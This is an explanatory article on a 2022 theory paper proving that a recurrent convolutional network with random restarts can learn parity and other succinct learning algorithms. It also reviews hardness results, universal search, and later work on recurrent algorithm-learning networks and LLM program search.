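# "Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms" (Goel, Kakade, Kalai and Zhang, 2022)

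## Why parity was hard for neural networks, and what was known before 2022

*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* is a theory paper by Surbhi Goel, Sham Kakade, Adam Tauman Kalai and Cyril Zhang, of the University of Pennsylvania, Harvard and Microsoft Research. They posted it on arXiv in September 2022 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They ask whether a neural network can discover an efficient learning algorithm on its own, and they prove that one design can. They ran no experiments, and they say the constants in the proof are far too large for practical use.

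A classifier is a function that assigns one of two labels to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam". A learning algorithm takes labelled examples and outputs a classifier. A trained neural network is a classifier, and the learning algorithm that produces it is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes one example or a small batch, computes how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and adjusts every weight a little to lower the error. People designed SGD, but the hope in the 2022 paper is that a network could learn to run a different learning algorithm that is better suited to the data.

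The test case is the parity function. A hidden subset of the d positions in a bit string determines the string's label, which is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare this to a light bulb and a row of switches. A few of the switches always toggle the bulb, and the rest do nothing. The task is to find the switches that work from random snapshots of the row and the bulb.

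### Solving parity with linear equations

Gaussian elimination, or row reduction, does this easily. Take three bits and three examples: 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0. Write s₁ = 1 if the first bit belongs to the hidden subset and s₁ = 0 if it does not, and likewise s₂ and s₃. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
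- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3.

There are 2ᵈ possible subsets of d bits, more than 10³⁰ for d = 100, but slightly more than d random examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. Sources differ on the running time. Goel and colleagues give O(d²), while *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, gives "cubic or better". Standard Gaussian elimination adds one row to another about d² times, and each row has d bits, so the total is about d² steps if adding a row counts as one step and about d³ if each bit counts separately. Either way the time is polynomial, which is enough for the theory.

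The method requires clean labels because elimination adds examples together, and errors accumulate in the sums. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1), which quickly approaches 1/2 as s grows. Kalai had studied parity with noisy labels two decades earlier, with Avrim Blum and Hal Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Everything below concerns parity without noise, where an easy algorithm exists but ordinary network training still fails to match it.

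### Why the gradient says almost nothing about the answer

If bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, a parity is the product of the hidden bits. Over uniformly random inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 and the parity of bits 1 and 3 agree exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which happens on four of the eight possible three-bit inputs. A guess with one wrong bit therefore has 50% accuracy, the same as a guess with every bit wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner that measures only correlations gets no feedback on which parts of its guess are right until the whole guess is right.

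Gradients inherit the problem. Suppose the network computes f(x), the true label is y, and the error is ½(y − f(x))². Averaged over inputs, the derivative with respect to one weight is

E[f · ∂f] − E[y · ∂f],

where ∂f is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. The first term does not involve the target at all. The second is the correlation between the target parity and ∂f, a function that depends only on the network. Because the 2ᵈ parities are mutually uncorrelated, the squared correlations of any one function with all of them add up to at most 1, provided that its values lie between −1 and 1. The average squared correlation is then at most 2⁻ᵈ. For d = 100 the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of about 10⁻¹⁵, and since an average over m examples carries a sampling error of roughly 1/√m, seeing it would take some 10³⁰ examples.

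Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made this argument directly about gradients in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends it to families of functions that are only nearly independent. The older and more general form is the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner can only ask for the average of some function over the data, never for an individual example, and the answer is accurate only to within a tolerance τ. One query can distinguish only about 1/τ² candidate parities from the rest. For a hidden subset of k bits out of d, the number of queries divided by τ² must therefore be of order dᵏ, which is hardly better than trying every subset.

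Gradient descent on large batches is a learner of this kind. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on a network of polynomial size, with up to 2^(d/10) steps, beats random guessing by less than 2^(−d/10). They assume noise in the updates, but it can be exponentially small. Gaussian elimination would still work with the same amount of noise on the labels, so the failure comes from the averaging rather than the data.

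They also showed the failure in practice by training a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid. Each square was black or white at random, and the label was the parity of the black squares. The network fitted the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed little more than 169 examples.

Some parities are still learnable in practice. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits hidden among ten to thirty, and SGD found them, usually after a long stretch with no visible progress. The number of steps grew roughly as dᵏ, where d is the number of input bits and k is the number in the parity, as the theory predicts. Edelman and colleagues gave a lower bound on the resources needed: training fails on some parity if the number of weights times the number of training steps times (roughly)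 the number of examples, divided by the probability of success, is less than half the number of possible subsets. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, which is few enough for training to be feasible, but about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 out of 100.

The statistical query bound also shows only that each algorithm has *some* parity it cannot learn. It does not explain why one fixed parity, such as that of all the squares in the grid, should be hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, partly fill this gap by proving that networks with one hidden layer, trained by slightly perturbed gradient descent, fail on any fixed parity above a minimal size. Their result covers a narrower class of networks than the query argument, but it gives a more realistic account of why learning fails.

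### Representing a function is not learning it

Results about the power of neural networks are easy to misread here, because three different claims go under similar names.

Researchers have known for decades that neural networks can *represent* parity, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it. A network with a single hidden layer can compute any function of d bits, and k hidden units are enough for a parity of k bits. This doesn't show that a network can learn parity, since a lookup table can also represent any function of d bits and is not a good learner.

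Another is that a network can simulate a computer. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes on a tape. They stored the whole tape in the digits of one number, which requires extreme precision. Later authors proved similar results for variants of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Since a Turing machine can run Gaussian elimination, suitable weights for learning parity exist, but the theorems provide no method for finding them.

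The key claim for the 2022 paper is that training finds the weights in reasonable time and from a reasonable number of examples, which is much harder to establish than that such weights exist. Finding the weights that best fit a training set is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can even compete with the best network of polynomial size on every problem. A more modest aim is to compete with every efficient learning algorithm that has a short description, and this was already possible without neural networks.

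### Universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search procedure for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs every program, starting with the shortest, shares the computing time among them, and stops when one produces a correct solution. A classifier has no such yes-or-no check, but the procedure can be adapted to learning by estimating each classifier's error on held-out examples.

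Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, worked this out. Given n examples and a time limit T(n), the procedure lists the first log n Turing machines and runs each of them on 99% of the examples, cutting it off at the time limit. It then measures the error of each resulting classifier on the remaining 1% and returns the best one. If some learning algorithm that respects the time limit has expected error G(n) after n examples, then for large enough n the universal learner has expected error of at most

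G(0.99n) + 15√(log log n / n).

The first term comes from setting 1% of the data aside. The second comes from the risk of choosing the wrong classifier. It is small because there are only log n classifiers to compare, and the uncertainty in the comparison grows only with the logarithm of their number. Total running time exceeds T(n) by at most a polylogarithmic factor. The same procedure works for every data distribution, and if the best algorithm's error shrinks like n^(−α) with α below 1/2, the universal learner's error shrinks at the same rate.

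The result holds only for "large enough n". Machine number k joins the list only when n exceeds roughly exp(k), and a program's number grows exponentially with its length. A ten-bit program therefore joins only after about 2¹⁰²⁴, or 10³⁰⁸, examples. Nakkiran acknowledges this and presents the result as a theoretical curiosity and a warning about purely asymptotic analysis.

Universal search learns parity because Gaussian elimination is a short program. Goel and colleagues describe this argument as folklore and cite Levin for it, but not Nakkiran. They grant that universal search already achieves the kind of optimality they want, but object that it is hopeless in an ordinary programming language, where a random string of characters almost never compiles. Optimal learning of this kind was therefore already known to be possible, and their result adds that a neural network with random starting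 weights can do it.

### Building the algorithm into the starting weights

The other predecessor, *On the universality of deep learning* (the NeurIPS 2020 version of Abbe and Sandon's work), did use neural networks and SGD. It proved that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then SGD on some polynomial-size network can learn it too, with nearly the same accuracy. The theorem covers parity. It does not contradict the hardness results, because its SGD processes one example at a time. A single example gives the learner an equation about the hidden subset, and averaging over a large batch destroys that equation. The theorem fails when the batches are large enough.

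The network in Abbe and Sandon's proof consists of a circuit and a memory. The circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates, built from neurons, and carries out the steps of the chosen learning algorithm. The input of every gate stays in a region where the neuron's response is flat, so its gradient is zero and training does not change the circuit. Each memory unit stores one bit in the sign of a weight. To change that bit, the circuit opens a path from the weight to the output, so that the next SGD step flips the sign. But when the network's prediction is correct, the error is zero, so the gradient vanishes and no bit can change. In the general construction, the network therefore outputs random guesses during training, so that about half of the examples produce a nonzero error, and it switches to real predictions once it has processed enough examples.

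SGD is used here to write to memory, not to improve the network gradually. Abbe and Sandon say that running the algorithm directly would be far more efficient, and that the network needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units in one version of the proof. A different response function for the neurons would reduce that to about a thousand. The theorem shows that nobody can prove a general limit on SGD without restricting the network or its starting weights.

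Abbe and Sandon's starting weights do not depend on which parity is the target, but they already contain the algorithm for learning parities, so the result does not show that a network can discover one. Abbe and Sandon also note that one could build in a universal search over short programs, so that a single set of starting weights would work for every problem learnable within a given polynomial limit. Goel and colleagues reply that such a search is itself a parity-learning algorithm that someone has to write into the network, and that it is more complicated than Gaussian elimination.

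Random starting weights would not form the right circuit by luck in any realistic time. A circuit has no loops, so each step of a computation needs its own gates, and the circuit grows with the algorithm's running time. Even at O(d²), Gaussian elimination on 1,000 bits takes on the order of a million gates. If each gate had an even chance of coming out right, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in 2^1,000,000. A program with loops, however, can carry out elimination in the same few lines for ten bits or ten thousand. Goel and colleagues therefore repeat one small set of weights across the whole network, so that the number of weights that must come out right by chance depends on the program's length rather than its running time.

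## What the paper proves and how its network works

The usual standard for guaranteeing that a network learns well is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner knows a class of classifiers, such as all parities on d bits, but not which member of the class labels the examples. The examples come from an arbitrary distribution, which is also unknown to the learner. For any ε and δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples. An efficient learner does this with time and data that grow polynomially in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. Gaussian elimination is an efficient PAC learner for parities.

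Goel and colleagues use a different standard. Their learner has to do nearly as well as the best *learning algorithm* in some family, and they call this probably algorithmically optimal (PAO) learning. Let 𝓑 be a family of learning algorithms, Z a set of m examples, and Z′ a further set of M examples from the same distribution. A polynomial-time learner A is a PAO learner for 𝓑 if

Pr[ err(A(Z, Z′)) ≤ min_{B ∈ 𝓑} err(B(Z)) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

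for every distribution, every m and every ε and δ, provided that M is at least some fixed polynomial in d, m, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here err is the probability of mislabelling a new example. The competitors in 𝓑 get only Z. The learner A also gets Z′, to make up for not knowing in advance which member of 𝓑 suits the data.

The definition does not assume that any classifier fits the labels. If the labels are coin flips, every algorithm has an error of 1/2, and A only has to match that. A's error must be close to zero if the labels follow a parity, 𝓑 includes Gaussian elimination, and m is somewhat larger than d.

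### Why the learner does not compete with the best network

A more ambitious aim would be to match the best neural network of polynomial size. The obstacle is computing time, not data. The number of examples a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so, as Servedio points out, polynomially many examples are enough even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

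The argument comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn a one-way function into a family of pseudorandom functions, in which a secret key selects one member. Anyone with the key can compute that function quickly, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Rivest explains in *Cryptography and Machine Learning* that these functions have small circuits, but no efficient learner can even approximate them, because a learner that predicted the outputs better than chance could tell them apart from coin flips.

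Any function that a small circuit can compute, a small network can compute too. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) notes that a feed-forward network of size roughly T can compute anything computable in time T. So on pseudorandom labels, some polynomial-size network makes no errors, while every efficient learner has an error rate close to 50%.

Goel and colleagues cite this result from Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Kearns and Valiant credit it to Goldreich and his co-authors, and prove hardness for much simpler classes under more specific assumptions. One such class is constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network. An efficient learner for these circuits, even one only slightly better than guessing, could break the RSA cryptosystem. An eavesdropper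 can encrypt any number of messages with the public key, and each message paired with its encryption is a training example for the decryption function. The owner of the private key has a small circuit for that function, so a good enough learner would be able to decrypt messages without the key.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that these worst-case results make no assumptions about the data and do not show that practical networks are unlearnable. They do rule out a general guarantee of competing with the best network. PAO learning avoids this problem because its competitors are efficient, so they also fail on pseudorandom labels. The set of competitors is also far smaller. Goel and colleagues compare the kilobytes of source code in a learning program with the terabytes that a large model's weights can occupy.

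### Turing-optimality

The main result concerns the family of all short, fast programs. For constants s and k, let 𝓑(s, k) be the set of Turing machines that have at most s states, run for at most (2dm)ᵏ steps on m examples of d bits, and output a classifier as a Boolean circuit. Without the circuit requirement, a learner could finish quickly by leaving most of the computation to a classifier that is very slow to evaluate. A learner is Turing-optimal if it is a PAO learner for 𝓑(s, k) for every s and k.

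One polynomial-time learner can match machines with arbitrarily high polynomial time limits because M, the number of extra examples, may depend on s and k. The learner's time limit is a polynomial in the size of its input, so extra examples give it more time. Goel and colleagues also show how to convert a learner that needs s and k as settings into one that does not. The converted learner tries all combinations of settings up to M^(1/10), stops any run that takes too long, and picks the classifier that does best on held-out examples. Once M is large enough, the right settings are among those it tries.

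A Turing-optimal learner PAC-learns every class that any algorithm can PAC-learn efficiently. Suppose an efficient PAC learner P needs at most (d/εδ)ᵏ examples. P takes ε and δ as inputs, but the machines in 𝓑(s, k) take only data, so we set both to m^(−1/(3k)), where m is the number of examples available. P then needs dᵏm^(2/3) examples, which is at most m once m reaches d^(3k). P is now a single program with a fixed number of states and a polynomial running time, so it belongs to one of the families that the Turing-optimal learner has to match. With enough data, P's error is at most ε/2 and the Turing-optimal learner's error is at most ε/2 higher, so the Turing-optimal learner's error is at most ε.

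This holds even for algorithms that nobody has found. A formula in disjunctive normal form is an OR of ANDs, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and not x₄)". Servedio reports that the fastest known PAC learner for formulas with polynomially many terms takes about 2^(d^(1/3)) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If a polynomial-time learner exists, every Turing-optimal learner already learns these formulas in polynomial time.

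### The theorem, and how restarts make it reliable

Theorem 1 is about a single training run. Take any learning algorithm B that a Turing machine with s states can run in at most t steps on m examples of d bits. Goel and colleagues prove that SGD on their network, which has depth L = c₁(t + m + d), produces a classifier f with

err(f) ≤ err(B(Z)) with probability at least s^(−c₂s²),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and the probability is over the random starting weights. The exponent comes from counting. On the order of s² weights must come out right, and each has on the order of s possible values. The probability is extremely small, but it does not depend on d, m or t. The chance of finding Gaussian elimination is therefore the same for bit strings of any length. The numbers in the network need only about log s bits of precision, far less than Siegelmann and Sontag needed to store a whole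 tape in one number.

Corollary 2 uses random restarts to turn this small chance of success into a reliable learner. If one run succeeds with probability p, then R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴿ, which is at most e^(−pR). About (1/p) ln(2/δ) runs bring the chance that they all fail below δ/2. If p were 1/1,000, 5,300 runs would leave a 0.5% chance that every run failed. The network needs on the order of s^(cs²) log(1/δ) runs for some constant c, and this number is constant for fixed s and δ. The corollary as printed has s instead of s² in the exponent, which the appendix corrects.

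To find a run that succeeded, the learner tests the classifiers on held-out examples, called the validation set, and returns the one with the lowest error, as in Nakkiran's universal search. The validation set needs on the order of log(R/δ)/ε² examples, and log R is only about s² log s. Servedio describes the same procedure as a general way to raise a PAC learner's chance of success from 1% to nearly 100%. In the PAO definition, Z is the training set and the validation examples come from Z′. The definition formally allows only deterministic learners that output circuits, so Goel and colleagues convert the network into a circuit and extract the random bits they need from additional examples.

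### The network from input to output

The network first appends a 1 to the input x and passes the result, (x, 1), to a memory layer. Its weight matrix W has d + 1 columns and m + 1 rows, one row for each training example and one spare. The layer multiplies each column of W by the matching entry of (x, 1), which gives a grid of the same shape. Extra columns of 1s to the right of the grid provide working space.

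The filter is a small five-layer network that takes a 3 × 3 patch of the grid and computes a new value for the middle cell. The full network is convolutional because it applies the filter at every cell to produce a new grid, and recurrent because it performs this step L times with the same filter. The grid is surrounded by a border with the value 1/6, which no cell inside ever takes, so the filter can detect the edge.

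A two-layer network, the output head, then converts each cell separately into a number. The prediction is the sum of these numbers over the main grid, excluding the working space.

Only the filter and the head have sizes that don't depend on the data. The memory layer has (m + 1)(d + 1) weights, or roughly m times d. These weights start at zero and SGD changes them, while the filter and head keep their random starting weights throughout training.

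For every Turing machine with s states, Goel and colleagues construct a filter and head that make the network run that machine. Each cell has to carry several pieces of information in one number, so they write its value in base 3 with the digits −1, 0 and 1:

- The units digit distinguishes the working space from the main grid.
- The digit worth 1/3 is the symbol on the tape: −1, 1 or blank.
- The digit worth 1/9 is the phase: −1 for storing, 1 for computing, 0 for undecided.
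- The digit worth 1/27 is 1 if the machine's head is at this cell.
- The remaining digits give the machine's state, if its head is there.

A main-grid cell with the symbol 1, in the computing phase and without the machine's head, has the value 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9.

### Memorization: one example per row

SGD processes the examples one at a time, and each step fills one row of W. Before step i, the first i − 1 rows contain earlier examples and the rest are zero. The filter can find the next free row from a 3 × 3 patch alone, because a cell in that row is zero while the cell above it is either full or part of the border. It sets such cells to −1/9, which marks the storing phase. In each later layer, the mark spreads one row up and one row down until it covers every cell of the main grid.

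The head converts −1/9 to 0, so the network outputs f = 0 for every training example. The difference y − f in the squared error ½(y − f)² therefore equals y. Since y is never zero, every example produces a gradient, which makes the random guesses in Abbe and Sandon's construction unnecessary here.

The gradient must also reach only the row that SGD is filling. The filter has a derivative of 1 with respect to the middle cell in that row and 0 elsewhere. The head has a slope of 18 at −1/9, so the derivative of the output with respect to a weight in that row is 18 times the matching entry of (x, 1). For weights in all other rows, the derivative is zero.

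Take x = (1, −1) with label y = −1. The extended input is (1, −1, 1). The gradient of the error for the free row is −18y times this vector, which is (18, −18, 18). SGD subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, 1/54, and the row changes from (0, 0, 0) to

(−1/3, 1/3, −1/3).

The last entry is y/3, and the others are y/3 times the bits of x. The signs of the entries therefore determine both the label y and the input x.

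When the next input arrives, the memory layer multiplies the stored row by it. For the input (−1, −1), the row appears in the grid as (1/3, −1/3, −1/3). All entries are still 1/3 or −1/3, so the filter still detects a full row, but the stored example is scrambled. To make it recoverable, training ends with a dummy example whose bits and label are all 1. This fills the last row with 1/3, so for any later input that row appears as a copy of the input, here (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3). Multiplying the signs of the two rows column by column gives (−, +, −), the signs of the original row. The simulated Turing machine does this multiplication before it starts on the learning problem.

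This requires a filter with the right derivatives as well as the right outputs. Because a cell can take only finitely many values, there are finitely many possible patches. Goel and colleagues build the filter from groups of neurons, each group active for one patch, with the slope set to 1 or 0 as needed. The weights come from a finite list that depends only on s, so a random draw can get all of them exactly right.

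### Communication: from storing to computing

The filter has to behave differently once the memory is full, but no 3 × 3 patch contains the whole memory. It therefore checks a corner cell of the bottom row, which is identifiable by the border on two sides. A nonzero symbol there means that the last row is full, so the filter sets that cell's phase to computing and places the machine's head on it.

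The new phase spreads up, down, left and right, one cell per layer. Crossing the grid takes about m + d layers, which accounts for those two terms in the depth. The computation can start before the new phase has crossed the grid, because the machine's head stays put for its first step and then moves at most one cell per layer, so the new phase is always ahead of it.

### Computation: one layer per step

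At each step, a Turing machine uses a fixed table to look up a new state, a new symbol and a move, based on its current state and the symbol under its head. The step changes only the cell under the head and perhaps the neighbouring cell to which the head moves, so a 3 × 3 patch contains all the information needed to update its middle cell. If the head is at the middle cell, the filter writes the new symbol and removes the head unless it stays put. If the head is at a neighbouring cell and the table moves it to the middle cell, the filter adds the head and the new state there. Otherwise, the filter copies the old value. Each layer therefore performs one step, so t steps take t layers.

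The tape is a two-dimensional grid instead of the usual line. Each example has its own row, and the grid's edges mark where it ends. On a line, the machine would have to track where each example ends, and storing d in its state would make s grow with the data. Converting an ordinary machine to this format multiplies the number of states by a constant and the running time by a polynomial factor.

When the machine finishes, its answer is in the top left corner and the rest of the main grid is blank. The corner cell has a value of about 1/9 + 1/3 or 1/9 − 1/3, and the blank cells have the value 1/9. The head converts the corner value to 1 or −1 and the blank values to 0, so the sum is the machine's answer. The network runs the whole learning algorithm again on the stored training set for every prediction, and never extracts a compact classifier from the data.

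### Why the network shares weights in both directions

Suppose a random draw produces a working filter with probability p. If each of the L layers had its own filter, all of them would have to work, and the probability would fall to pᴸ. With p = 1/1,000 and only 100 layers, that is 10⁻³⁰⁰. If every cell had its own filter, the exponent would be the number of cells. In both cases the number of restarts needed would grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A Turing machine uses the same table at every place on the tape and at every moment, so a network can simulate one with a single filter throughout. The memory layer's weights are not shared, but they start at zero and SGD fills them in, so they do not depend on the random draw.

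The reused part of a network must also be small enough for random restarts to find its weights. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a single neuron can simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine when it runs repeatedly, with each output added to its next input. However, the number of weights in that neuron grows roughly with the square of the machine's running time, so random restarts would have no realistic chance of finding them. Magen and colleagues instead make learning efficient by using training data that include every intermediate step of the computation.

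## What random search does in the proof, and what could replace it

Goel and colleagues describe their network as the first that provably discovers an efficient parity-learning algorithm in polynomial time. "Discovers" is fair in that nobody writes the algorithm into the network. But SGD does not find it either, because the learning rate for the filter and the output head is zero. However long it trains, the network has a program for Gaussian elimination only if the random draw contained one.

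Even in a successful run, the squared error stays at ½ throughout training because the network outputs 0 for every training example. It starts making accurate predictions only once the memory is full.

The proof could work without SGD. Goel and colleagues point out that the same argument works for a network that takes the whole training set as a single input, using only random draws and the validation set. They added the memory layer so that the network could learn from one example at a time, as networks normally do. They describe their use of gradients as "far from making local greedy progress on an objective", and they list using SGD for more than memorization as a future improvement.

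### Why the hardness of parity does not apply

As with Abbe and Sandon's network, the hardness results for averaged gradients do not apply, because each SGD step uses a single example and copies it into the memory.

Averaging over a batch of examples would destroy that copy. Over many random examples, the entry for bit b would become one third of the average of y · x_b, the correlation between the parity and that bit. This correlation is zero for any parity of two or more bits, and so is the average of y in the last column, so a large batch would produce a row of near-zeros whatever the hidden subset. Even a batch of two breaks the construction, because entries on which the two examples disagree cancel to 0, while the filter requires every entry of a full row to be 1/3 or −1/3.

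In 2021, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues extended the earlier construction, which has a built-in algorithm, to small batches. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their own construction can be extended in the same way.

### What the search costs

Goel and colleagues do not calculate how much computation the search needs for any particular program, but their rough counts are enough to calculate a guaranteed chance of success. They estimate about 10⁴s² weights, each with 384s + 5 possible values, where s is the number of states of the Turing machine. For s = 2, that makes 40,000 weights with 773 possible values each. The guaranteed chance that one run succeeds is then 773^(−40,000), or about 10^(−115,500).

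Listing the machines directly takes far less computation. A two-state machine's table has 2 × 3 = 6 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry specifies one of two new states, one of three symbols and one of five moves (up, down, left, right or stay), which makes 30 options. There are 30⁶ such tables, about 7.3 × 10⁸, few enough for a laptop to list.

The first figure is only a lower bound on the chance of success, because it counts one setting of the weights for each program and others work equally well. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, does not change what the filter computes. With four hidden layers of 200 neurons, such swaps produce up to about 10^1,500 equivalent settings, which changes the exponent only slightly. Nobody has counted the unrelated settings that would also work.

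However, 10⁴s² weights may be too few. The layer widths in the paper imply about three times as many. The appendix also builds the filter from a general lemma that requires separate neurons for every possible 3 × 3 patch. Even with only three possible symbols per cell, there are 19,683 such patches, far too many for 200 neurons. A smaller filter may exist, but the appendix does not construct one. This affects the constant but not the main result, because the number of patches does not depend on the amount of data.

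Most of this search time has little to do with the program. The filter also has to find the free row, let the gradient through in the right place, detect when the memory is full and spread the signal to start computing. This machinery is the same for every program, but each random draw has to get all of it right. Someone could build it by hand and draw only the table at random, which would bring the search time close to that of listing machines. The network would then contain a hand-written interpreter, but the learning algorithm would still be found by random search.

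The gap also widens with the size of the program. There are (15s)^(3s) tables with s states, so the exponent grows roughly as s log s, while the exponent for the random filter grows as s² log s. In their original submission, Goel and colleagues gave the number of weights as proportional to s, which would have made the two exponents grow at the same rate. They acknowledge the error in a footnote to the revised version, but Corollary 2 still uses the old s in both the size of the validation set and the number of restarts.

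Neither method is practical for a program of useful size. With 20 states, there are already about 10¹⁴⁹ tables.

### Is this program enumeration in another form?

An obvious objection is that the network adds nothing to Levin's search, because testing a list of Turing machines on a validation set gives the same guarantee with less computation. Goel and colleagues complain that random text almost never compiles. This applies to languages such as Python, but every table in a list of Turing machines is a valid machine, and a random filter is much less likely than one of those machines to do anything useful.

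Part of their answer is that the result is asymptotic. A polynomial-time algorithm can be slower in practice than an exponential-time one, but computer scientists still find the distinction useful. Similarly, a practical learner that is not Turing-optimal may need vastly more resources than a Turing-optimal one on some kinds of data, and researchers can ask whether those kinds matter.

Goel et al. also stress that the architecture is simple. A programmer could describe it in a standard library such as PyTorch, and it consists of convolution, recurrence, SGD and restarts, all of which people already use. This is an advance on a network with a learning algorithm wired into it. The starting weights are less standard, because practitioners usually draw weights from a continuous range rather than a finite list.

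Goel and colleagues' most interesting reply is that exhaustive search may be unavoidable for algorithmic problems. As evidence, they mention beam search, in which a language model keeps several promising partial outputs instead of one, and the generation of chains of thought. But in both methods a trained model restricts the search to a tiny, promising part of the space, so they are evidence that search helps but not that it has to be exhaustive.

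### Training the filter by gradient descent

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues had already trained networks of this general shape by gradient descent in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). Each network applied a small block of convolutional layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time. The researchers trained them on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones with more repetitions. A network trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra repetitions. Networks of similar depth without shared weights did worse.

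These networks learn to solve a puzzle given as input, not to learn from labelled examples. They are therefore evidence about whether gradient descent can find a reusable program in a shared filter, but not about parity learning itself.

One of the tasks does involve parity. The network receives a string of bits and outputs, at each position, the parity of all the bits so far. This is much easier than the hidden-subset problem. There is no hidden subset to find, and each correct output depends only on the previous output and one new bit, so the labels contain every intermediate step.

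The early networks' answers got worse after too many repetitions, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. To address it, they gave the network the original puzzle again at every repetition, so the puzzle remained available throughout. During training, they also ran the block a random number of times, discarded the gradients from those repetitions, and trained the network to improve on the resulting partial solution. This stopped the network from learning steps that worked only at a particular repetition, such as the fifth.

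With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74% of 201 × 201 mazes. One 801 × 801 maze took 20,000 repetitions, equivalent to about 100,000 layers. On running parity, networks trained on 32-bit strings reached 97% accuracy on 512-bit strings, while the older design scored 0%.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, investigated which algorithm the maze network had learned and found that dead-end filling was the best match. In a maze without loops, this method repeatedly blocks every square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the path is left. Each step depends only on neighbouring squares, so it suits a small filter that runs at every position.

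The network's output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, the network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 that otherwise resembled the training mazes. Dead-end filling cannot remove a loop, because a loop has no dead end, and the network failed in the same way, leaving loops in its answers.

But the match with dead-end filling was incomplete. In every training maze, the start was itself a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a narrow range of cases learns something that differs from the intended goal outside that range. Adding even a few mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on mazes with loops but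 did not help with larger ones, and they could not identify the algorithm that the retrained networks used.

Gradient descent can therefore find something close to a general program in a few hours on one graphics card, which random restarts could not do. However, it is not guaranteed to succeed. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) report in *DART* that recurrent reasoning models often become unstable on hard inputs, or never reach a correct answer however long they run. They reduce these problems by training the models towards slightly blurred versions of the correct answer and using a second network to score the outputs.

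### Letting a language model propose the programs

The other option is to keep the search and the validation set but draw candidates from a better source than random weights. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LLM-PV, for "propose and verify". It does not cite the 2022 paper, and LLM-PV is not derived from that work, but both build on the idea of universal search.

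A task consists of 200 labelled examples, each 100 bits long in the parity tasks. A language model receives 100 of them and writes a short Python function that should reproduce the labels. It does this up to five times. The system runs each function on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The system never gives the model these scores. Final accuracy is measured on another 10,000 examples.

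LLM-PV needs about (1/p) ln(2/δ) proposals, where p is the probability that one attempt is good enough. The same formula gives the number of random restarts the RCNN needs, but there p is the tiny chance of drawing the right filter, while in LLM-PV it depends on the language model's knowledge and reasoning ability.

The parity tasks differ in which of the 100 bits are included in the parity. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance. "Tools" means that OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking could write and run code.

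| Method | All 100 bits | First 50 bits | 3 random bits | 10 random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
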